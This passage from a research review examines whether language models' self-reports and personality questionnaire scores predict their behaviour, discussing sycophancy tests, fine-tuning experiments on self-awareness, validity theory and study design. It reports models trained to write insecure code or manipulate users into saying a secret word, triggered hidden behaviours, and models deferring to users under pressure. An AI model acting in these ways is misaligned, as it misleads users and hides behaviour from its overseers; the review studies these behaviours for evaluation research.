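The average over the first three tasks was 0.40 in a shared conversation. The researchers call this human-level because reviews of human studies report values of about 0.25 to 0.50.

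However, the two figures measure different things. The human correlation compares people who differ in how strongly they intend to do something. Each model's correlation comes from 54 runs, half with each strategy, that otherwise differed only in temperature, random seed and a short system prompt. On every task except the card game, the results formed two clusters, one for each strategy, with no steady trend within either. A positive correlation on these tasks means that a model follows a strategy more closely when it has rated that strategy higher. It does not mean that the models with the strongest intention to defer also defer the most.

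Big Five scores from the same kind of conversation barely predicted behaviour. In each of the first three tasks, the most predictive trait correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed a statistically significant relationship, fewer than expected by chance, and only one of those had the expected sign.

This comparison puts the Big Five at a disadvantage. When the researchers repeated the BFI under matched settings, a model's scores on the two occasions correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. A score with a reliability of 0.10 cannot correlate above √0.10, or about 0.32, with any other measure. Stated intentions correlated at 0.53 between occasions, partly because the items named two contrasting strategies. The researchers reject unreliability as an explanation because the BFI's alphas matched those found in humans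 when the models had personas, but the comparison with intentions used no personas. As in Han and colleagues' experiment, there were almost no real differences between runs for the BFI to measure.

Comparing the 11 models' average scores avoids that problem, but the results are mixed. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as people with higher neuroticism do. Models with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, which is the opposite of what research on humans suggests.

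### Earlier answers as instructions

When a model rates a strategy and then starts a task in the same conversation, the questionnaire items and its ratings are still in its context. It may follow the strategy because that text mentions and endorses it, even if neither the rating nor the behaviour reflects a lasting tendency. Models readily continue a pattern of earlier answers, which Sandhan and colleagues showed by falsifying those answers.

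Models behaved differently depending on which questionnaire items came before the task. They turned over an average of 8.1 cards after items about avoiding losses, 18.9 after items about seeking gains, and 8.9 with no questionnaire in the conversation. On the moral dilemmas, they switched to the user's side 0% of the time after items about independent judgement, 43% after items about deferring, and 55% with no questionnaire.

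Even the BFI, which mentions no strategy, changed the models' behaviour. With a completed BFI in the conversation, they turned over 13.2 cards and switched sides on only 17% of the dilemmas. Asking a model about itself can therefore alter the behaviour the questions are meant to predict.

When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were given in separate conversations, answering the questionnaire could no longer influence behaviour, and the link between intention and sycophancy disappeared. This was because the behaviour changed, with a correlation of −0.02 between the two kinds of session, while the ratings correlated at 0.59. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never deferred after rating items about independence, but deferred on most dilemmas in a new conversation. An auditor who gave both the questionnaire and the test in one conversation would have missed the sycophancy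 in all three models.

In people, the link between self-report and behaviour does not depend on keeping the questionnaire in view. Some of the human studies behind the 0.25 to 0.50 range recorded behaviour some time after asking about intentions. The figures from separate conversations are therefore a fairer comparison with human results, and they are also closer to how people use chatbots.

The remaining link for confidence is less general than its average correlation of 0.53 suggests. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B) had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the others had correlations of 0.15 or below. It is also less clear what a high match score means in that task, because the two strategies are not opposites and a model can be both well calibrated and stable.

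The link for implicit bias survived fully, but it is negative. Models tended to express a stronger intention to sort words without bias than to sort them by intuition, but then sorted them stereotypically. Most models were near the top of the bias scale in both kinds of session. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training has changed what models report more than their associations. The negative correlation is stable because both the fair intentions and the biased sorting are stable. It would be risky to conclude that fair-sounding models are biased as a rule, since three of the 11 models showed little or no such inversion when they answered and sorted in one conversation.

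### Asking a model about a tendency it was trained into

Researchers can also create a tendency in a model and then ask the model about it. Betley and colleagues introduced this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated it with several open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

In the experiment on risk, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on choices such as a smaller guaranteed reward against a 50% chance of a larger one, with the risky option as the correct answer. The training examples never described this tendency in words. The researchers then asked the model "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and had it rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. They also told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way that was.

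The researchers classified all of Gemma's answers as correctly describing the trained tendency. Models trained to write insecure code described this tendency in 82% to 85% of answers, while models trained to manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word described theirs in 56% to 72%.

Models trained on risky choices describe themselves as risk-seeking. They can't be repeating a stored sentence such as "this model likes risk", because the training examples contained no such sentence. The cause of these self-descriptions is disputed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the models must use privileged access to their own internals, meaning information an outside observer doesn't have. A simpler possibility is that training on risky choices also taught the models to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

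Some of the mechanistic evidence fits the simpler account, in which self-report and behaviour share a cause. Adding a single fixed direction to the model's activations, with no other training, was enough to produce the same self-descriptions. If that direction pushes the model's output towards risk whenever the subject comes up, it will affect both the choice of lottery and the answer to a question about risk. The answer would then be correct without any part of the model needing to inspect another.

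A shared cause is enough for self-reports to predict behaviour, as long as that cause persists. The prediction can fail when a tendency appears only under particular conditions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites a finding that models are less aware of their trained behaviour when a trigger, such as a certain phrase in the prompt, switches it on.

### Random preferences

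A model could also describe its preferences correctly by guessing what most people would want. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between one kind of thing, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Every option had five attributes, x₁ to x₅, and the character preferred the option with the higher total:

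U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The weights were random numbers between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is 80 and his weight for floor area is −20, he will take a small flat with high ceilings over a large flat with low ones, other things being equal. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

After training, the researchers used each model's new choices to estimate how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing as a given character. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report these weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the same models' reports correlated with those same weights at 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to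 about 0.75.

This is some of the best evidence that self-report can track behaviour, because neither common sense nor earlier answers in the conversation can explain the match. But the preferences belonged to characters the models were playing, so the respondent was a model with a persona.

A replication with other models only partly succeeded. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on 100 such characters. Models of all sizes learned the choices about equally well, but only the largest began to report the new weights accurately. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the reports correlated negatively with the choices.

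The amount of training mattered as well as model size. In an early version of another 32-billion-parameter model, choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but reports correlated with choices at only 0.25. In a later version from the same training run, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Two models can therefore make similar choices but differ greatly in how well they describe them. Checking self-reports in one model doesn't establish that they are accurate in another, or in the same model after an update.

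Atkinson and colleagues think that models begin to report their preferences accurately once training stores those preferences in layers early enough for the model's existing ability to put things into words to draw on them. As evidence, they found that training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model made its reports markedly more accurate than training all the layers.

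### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models the most specific kind of self-report question, which is how they would respond to an exact prompt. For example, they asked whether a model would choose the more wealth-seeking option, or what the second character of its reply would be. They then trained each model on its own answers to such questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

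"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with predictions by a second model trained on the first one's answers. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, so the advantage doesn't simply reflect which model is more capable. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although this training included no questions about GPT-4o itself.

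Before the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences between two models could explain why each predicts itself better than the other does. It tests models that have not been fine-tuned, asking them about grammar. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated judgements matched their own probabilities for sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

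In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard: a model introspects only if it represents its own internal states as such and doesn't just use them to produce an answer. Predicting a reply by starting to compute it would not meet this standard, nor would reporting trained preferences from stored knowledge about itself. They conclude that current evidence doesn't show that any model meets it.

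A tester can use a model's predictions about its own behaviour if they are accurate. In a test of sycophancy, Llama was trained to predict whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" and reached 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. Llama's self-report was therefore informative, but no more accurate than predictions based on a record of its past behaviour.

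### Narrow questions and broad scales

These experiments show that models can accurately report particular tendencies of their own, sometimes in a new conversation and without any description of the tendency in their training examples. A Big Five scale requires much more than this, because its score must represent behaviour across many situations.

Bozoukov and colleagues found little sign of a general capacity for accurate self-report that a broad scale could draw on. The directions they identified for risky choices and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, with similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing one from the other barely changed the self-descriptions. When they applied the direction for insecure code and asked about risk, only about 10% of the answers described a preference for risk. A model's accurate answers about risk are therefore no reason to trust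 its answers about code, let alone about a broad trait such as conscientiousness.

A model's general self-rating can follow a general change in its behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models that became harmful in many ways after narrow fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful than before, and that the ratings reverted when further training made the models safe again. But this compares versions of the same model after training that changed its behaviour drastically. Ordinary chat models differ from each other much less, so self-ratings may not rank them correctly.

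*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used items about chat models' habits, which also predicted little of their behaviour. These items name an action but usually not the request or the circumstances. Even questions that named all three failed to predict sycophancy once the task moved to a new conversation.

The evidence supports using narrow questions whose answers someone has checked against behaviour for the same model and task. Having to check the answers limits how much work the questions can save. Binder and colleagues point out that, in their own tasks, anyone who wants to know how a model will respond to a prompt can run the prompt. Asking would be most useful for behaviour that is rare or dangerous to bring about, but that behaviour is also the hardest to check, and models are worse at reporting tendencies that appear only after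 a trigger.

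## Evidence that would connect scores with behaviour

Researchers can check a narrow question against one model's behaviour on one task. Trusting a broad trait score takes more evidence, and how much more depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Test theorists disagree about whether that intended conclusion is part of validity.

### Validity as an argument and validity as a cause

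Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that researchers validate interpretations and uses of scores rather than the tests themselves. They write out the inferences that lead from the answers to the conclusion, then check each one, concentrating on the most doubtful. For example, a company that wants to choose a chatbot by its agreeableness score has to assume that the ratings add up to a sensible total, that other runs and wordings would give much the same total, that the total reflects how the model treats users, and that using it leads to good choices.

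More ambitious claims need more support. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of a twenty-question statistics test. A lecturer who uses the test to grade a course may only need to check that the questions match what the course taught, but a university that interprets the same scores as aptitude for statistics needs much stronger evidence. Kane adds that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use. For example, a score could measure agreeableness well and still be a bad way to choose a chatbot if the most agreeable models flatter their users.

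Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a stricter condition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a test's validity does not depend on the evidence collected for it or on its usefulness for choosing students or chatbots. Correlations with other tests and a well-fitting factor analysis cannot settle whether a test is valid, because other causes could produce the same pattern.

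Borsboom and colleagues want a theory of how the attribute being measured produces the answers. Their example, as Hathcoat describes it, is a task in which children say which way a balance scale will tip. Developmental psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different ages, so researchers can write problems that a child with a particular strategy should get wrong and check whether the errors follow that pattern. A comparable theory for language models would have to explain how agreeableness leads a model to answer 4 instead of 3.

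### Four claims about a score

People who report a model's trait score may be making any of four claims, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Description:** the score summarises how the model answers this questionnaire under stated conditions | Repeated runs, rewordings and reordered options | Small changes of wording move the score a long way |
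| **Ranking:** the scores put models in a lasting order on the trait | The same order from new items and another questionnaire, with response bias under control | Other items for the same trait give a different order |
| **Prediction:** models with higher scores show more of a named behaviour in use | A correlation across independent models that simpler information cannot match | A result precise enough to rule out any useful correlation |
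| **Common cause:** one disposition produces both the answers and the behaviour | Experiments that change the disposition and move both | The behaviour changes and the score does not, or the reverse |

The ranking claim depends on the items working in the same way for every model. Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with MMLU, a knowledge benchmark that has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's total, but it would be absurd to call the model more intelligent in general as a result. Similarly, training a model to be polite could raise its agreeableness score through a few items about manners.

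A questionnaire score can predict behaviour even if the two have no common cause. For example, larger models might score higher on agreeableness and also give in to users less often because they had more of two separate kinds of training, one that affects their answers and one that affects the behaviour. The score would then predict the behaviour as long as developers kept training models in that way. Even if a disposition does influence both answers and behaviour, its influence may be too weak for the score to be a useful predictor.

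### A study of agreeableness and sycophancy

A team testing whether agreeableness scores predict sycophancy would first define each respondent as one dated version of a model, with no persona and with the same system prompt, temperature and reasoning effort throughout. An updated version would count as a new respondent. The team would give each model an agreeableness scale with balanced keys, one item per conversation, in several wordings. It would repeat every item perhaps 30 times, as Contreras did in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, and average the results.

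Before collecting any data, the team writes down which behaviour it will measure, the direction of the correlation it expects, and the smallest correlation that would be useful. The behaviour could be the share of moral dilemmas on which a model moves to the user's side after the user disagrees without giving a reason. The team would then predict that models with higher agreeableness scores move more often. Without a prediction made in advance, a correlation in either direction could be counted as a success, since someone could explain a negative one by saying that an agreeable model cares about the user's real interests. Sühr and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's advice that a test should put a theory in "grave danger", meaning that the theory should probably fail the test if it is false.

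The team presents the dilemmas in conversations that contain no questionnaire, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that the link between self-report and sycophancy disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. The team also needs many different dilemmas, because repeating a few of them only averages out the randomness in sampling a model's responses. If models' behaviour on any two dilemmas correlates at 0.05 across models, the reliability (Cronbach's alpha, calculated from the average correlation) is 0.17 for four dilemmas, 0.51 for twenty and 0.84 for a hundred.

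A program can count how often a model changes sides when each dilemma has two options. In open conversation, someone has to judge whether the model gave in or had a good reason to reconsider, and such judgements are noisy. In Contreras's study, a typical model's scores were based on 37 ratings, and their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on the quality being rated. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that a reliability of 0.80 would have taken about 90 ratings per model for the most reliably rated quality and about 330 for the least. Model judges cost less than human raters, but researchers first have to compare the two on the same replies. In Contreras's data, the model judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

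The team then has to compare the score with simpler information. They can predict each model's sycophancy from its developer, size and release date, and see whether adding the agreeableness score makes the predictions more accurate for models left out of the calculation. They can also compare the questionnaire with a small sample of the behaviour, such as ten dilemmas kept out of the main measure. If those ten predict the model's responses to the other hundred better than the questionnaire does, the questionnaire has little practical value for this purpose, even if its score does correlate with sycophancy.

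Finally, the team publishes its prediction formula and applies it unchanged to models released later. This guards against a formula that fits only because of choices the team made after seeing its original data. It also tests whether the relationship between scores and behaviour holds when developers change how they train their models.

### How many models the study needs

The usual approximation for the number of independent respondents needed to detect a correlation r is

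n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 (z = 0.310) takes about 85 models, and 0.5 (z = 0.549) takes about 29. A correlation of 0.2, which is ordinary between a human trait and a single act, would take about 194. For 0.4 the formula gives 47, close to the figure of about 50 in Contreras's paper, which used 25 models.

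The number of models also affects how to interpret a failure to find a correlation. If 85 independent models showed a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.21 to 0.21, which rules out a correlation of 0.3. With 29 models, it would run from −0.37 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

The r in the formula is the correlation the team will observe, which measurement error makes smaller than the true one. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.95. With twenty dilemmas, at the reliability of 0.51 calculated above, the expected correlation is 0.35 and the study needs about 62 models. With a hundred dilemmas, the expected correlation rises to 0.45 and about 37 models are enough. Dilemmas are easier to find than models, so it makes sense to add more dilemmas first.

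Finding 85 independent models is hard because models of one family share training data and methods. If a developer happens to train its models both to describe themselves warmly and to give in easily, five sizes of the same model will all fit the hypothesis, but all five reflect the same coincidence. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones. A single family can also affect the factors found in a questionnaire. When Contreras repeated his factor analysis without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor no longer matched the original. The similarity was 0.61, and only values of 0.95 or more count as equivalent.

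A rough formula for the effective number of models, if all families are the same size, is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ_x·ρ_y)

Here m is the number of models per family, and ρ_x and ρ_y are the shares of the variation in scores and in behaviour that lie between families. If 85 models come from 17 families of five, and 70% of the variation in each measure lies between families, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.96, so the 85 models are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. A study of them could detect a correlation of 0.5 but would often miss one of 0.3. Under the same assumptions, the 244 models from 49 families that Zierahn and colleagues tested would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones. A large enough study is therefore possible, though collecting the behavioural data would take a lot of work.

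### Changing the behaviour and rechecking the score

Even a strong correlation across 85 independent models would not establish a common cause. Hathcoat, following Borsboom, points out that differences in extraversion between people may explain why they answer differently even if extraversion never varies within any one person. Likewise, a pattern across models does not show how one model's score would change if it became more agreeable. Psychologists can rarely change a person's trait to test this, but Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can intervene directly on language models.

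Researchers could start with three copies of one open model. They would train the first on conversations in which the assistant drops its view whenever a user objects, and the second on the same conversations with an assistant that politely keeps its view. They would train the third on the same amount of unrelated text, to show the effect of extra training alone. None of the training text would mention agreeableness or related words, contain questionnaire items or have the assistant describe itself. The researchers would confirm on new topics that the copies differ in sycophancy, then give all three a full Big Five questionnaire in fresh conversations.

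If one disposition causes both the questionnaire scores and the behaviour, the copy of the model that gives in to users should score higher on agreeableness than the copy that does not, and the other four traits should change less. Balanced keying is essential because a model that has learned to go along with users may also agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content.

An unchanged score would be hard to interpret, however, because agreeableness is much broader than giving in to users. Training on one narrow habit may not change the broad trait. A better version would train the model on several agreeable behaviours, such as sharing credit and forgiving insults, and leave out disagreements with users. The training would then target neither sycophancy nor the questionnaire answers, so if it made the model more agreeable in general, both sycophancy and the score should rise. If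 only sycophancy rose, the questionnaire would have failed to measure a change in behaviour that it was supposed to reflect.

If training raised both a model's agreeableness score and how often it gives in, it might still have changed two separate things. Researchers could run the reverse experiment by training a model only to describe itself as agreeable. If it then gave in no more often than before, that would be evidence that a model's answers can change without a change in its behaviour. Researchers could also look for a direction in the model's activations whose removal undoes both increases.

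The fine-tuning experiments on risky choices came close to this test, since models trained on such choices described themselves as risk-seeking. But the researchers asked directly about risk, a much narrower subject than a trait scale covers. A test of agreeableness would also need several unrelated base models, because copies of one model share its peculiarities.

### Alternatives to self-report

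In a scenario test, or situational judgement test, the respondent reads about a situation and decides what to do. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to help develop 8,000 such items from 71 questionnaire statements. In one item, a person takes walks to clear their head, but the walks have become sociable instead of peaceful because they invite friends. The choices include walking alone and inviting another friend. When models wrote free-form answers, they refused to answer about 54% of the BFI's items but only 3% of the scenarios. Two psychologists could tell whether an option expressed a high or low level of the trait in 97.5% of a sample of 200.

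Those results show that models will take the test and that its options make sense to experts. The paper measures validity by how evenly the items cover each trait and whether scores move when a prompt assigns a trait. Neither measure compares a model's choices on the test with what it does in conversation. Changing the format can also change the ranking without improving it. In Contreras's study, scenarios and rated statements ranked the same models in unrelated orders.

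Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, turned BFI items into open questions about language use and had another model score the written answers. This removes the effect of option order. When they reversed the options on the ordinary BFI, the weighted kappa between the new and original answers was only 0.40. However, the answers are still replies to a questionnaire, and the scores now depend on the model that rates them.

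Projective tests present something ambiguous, such as an inkblot, and interpret what the respondent makes of it. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated inkblots, scenes and unfinished sentences so that they could not have been in the models' training data. Models responded as various personas, and another model scored the responses. For 15 anime characters, the BFI gave the correct level of a Big Five trait 37% of the time and the projective tests 24% to 33%, depending on the scoring model. For 15 simulated patients, the questionnaire gave the correct level of depression for two and the projective tests for three to six. Guessing among the four levels would get about four right.

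Wang and colleagues also found that job-interview and counselling prompts pushed questionnaire answers about suicidal thoughts in the healthier direction, while the projective results did not show the same consistent shift. This difference may only reflect noise, because the projective depression ratings under these prompts agreed with those under a neutral prompt no better than chance. The correct answers in this study were also labels attached to the personas, so it did not test whether the scores predict behaviour.

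*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses short decision tasks that were first tested on people. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then a reason, and GPT-5.4 converts the two into a trait score. The researchers kept 11 tasks on which the scores of 47 or 94 people correlated with their questionnaire answers, at 0.21 to 0.54. They revised and retested the tasks that failed, over three rounds. This procedure tends to keep some correlations that arose by chance, so the tasks need testing on a new sample of people, as the researchers acknowledge. The scoring itself looks dependable, since GPT-5.4 was within one point of the median of four human raters on 98.5% of 200 responses.

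When Yang and colleagues assigned high or low traits to 14 models, 12 matched the assigned level more closely on the questionnaire than in their decisions. For models without assigned traits, the researchers measured the average squared difference between questionnaire and decision scores. This measure can mislead, because Qwen3 1.7B had a smaller gap than people (0.19 against 0.45) by staying near the middle of both scales. The measure also does not show whether models with higher agreeableness scores on the questionnaire behave more agreeably. Across the 14 models, the published agreeableness scores from the two methods correlate at −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.45, so the sample is too small to establish whether they are related. The study's agreeableness tasks cover compassion and trust, and would not detect whether a model gives in to users.

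Using self-reports to select behavioural tasks also reverses the usual order, in which behaviour is used to check self-reports. Researchers who check a test against an outcome have to assume that the outcome is itself valid, and checking that outcome requires another one. Hathcoat calls this the problem of the criterion. It is less serious when the outcome is what people care about, or very close to it. A model's replies to ordinary requests are closer to what people care about than the way it allocates points in a hypothetical task.

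Of these methods, rating open conversations therefore has the strongest case, and Contreras's study shows that it works. People and model judges agreed moderately about how the 25 models behaved, although two people rating the same reply often differed. Using a program to count refusal phrases was simpler but failed as a substitute, because models that used more of these phrases got lower ratings for guardedness from people (a correlation of −0.42).

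Existing comparisons of replies can provide a similar measure without new conversations. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took pairs of replies to the same prompt and had a model choose the one that showed more of a trait, such as confidence. They then calculated how often the choice fell on a particular model's reply:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the replies differ on the trait, κ is agreement beyond chance, and strength is the product of the two. Suppose the replies differ in confidence in 600 of 1,000 pairs, so relevance is 0.60. If the target model's reply is the more confident one in 420 of those 600, agreement is 0.70. Chance would give 0.50, so κ is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40, and strength is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

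The same calculation shows which traits are more common in the replies people prefer. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' replies, users tended to prefer more structured formatting (0.17) and longer replies (0.16) and to reject more concise ones (−0.09). These are correlations, so users may not have been choosing for those traits. The method describes what models did in real use, but only relative to the other models in the data. It would reveal sycophancy only if enough conversations included a user who disagreed.

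### When to test the behaviour directly

For a common behaviour that is easy to elicit, a direct test usually makes the questionnaire unnecessary. Suppose models give in on 40% of dilemmas on average, and their rates differ with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing 40% for every model will typically be off by 20 points. An agreeableness score that correlates with sycophancy at 0.5, which is higher than any correlation Contreras found between self-report and people's ratings, reduces the typical error to 20 × √(1 − 0.25), or 17 points. Testing a model on ten randomly chosen dilemmas, about as many prompts as one BFI trait scale requires, gives an error of about √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or 15 points, and testing it on a hundred gives an error of about 5.

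The dilemmas have to resemble the situations that matter. A model that keeps its position on artificial moral questions may still give in when a user defends a bad business plan, and the sampling error above does not measure that difference. A direct test still requires less inference than a questionnaire, because there is no need to infer actions from self-descriptions.

Checking a questionnaire score against rare behaviour takes many conversations. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, testers need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Researchers could instead validate the score on milder, more common forms of the behaviour and assume that the relationship extends to the severe form. In Kane's terms, that assumption is a separate inference and needs its own evidence, such as scores from models known to differ in the severe behaviour because they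 were trained to.

A broad score could also save work if it predicted many behaviours. One agreeableness scale might then replace separate tests of flattery, giving in, hostility and unfair treatment of users. The team in the example would have shown only that the score predicts sycophancy. To support the broader use, it would have to repeat the behavioural half of the study for each of the other behaviours, but it could reuse the questionnaire scores and the panel of models.
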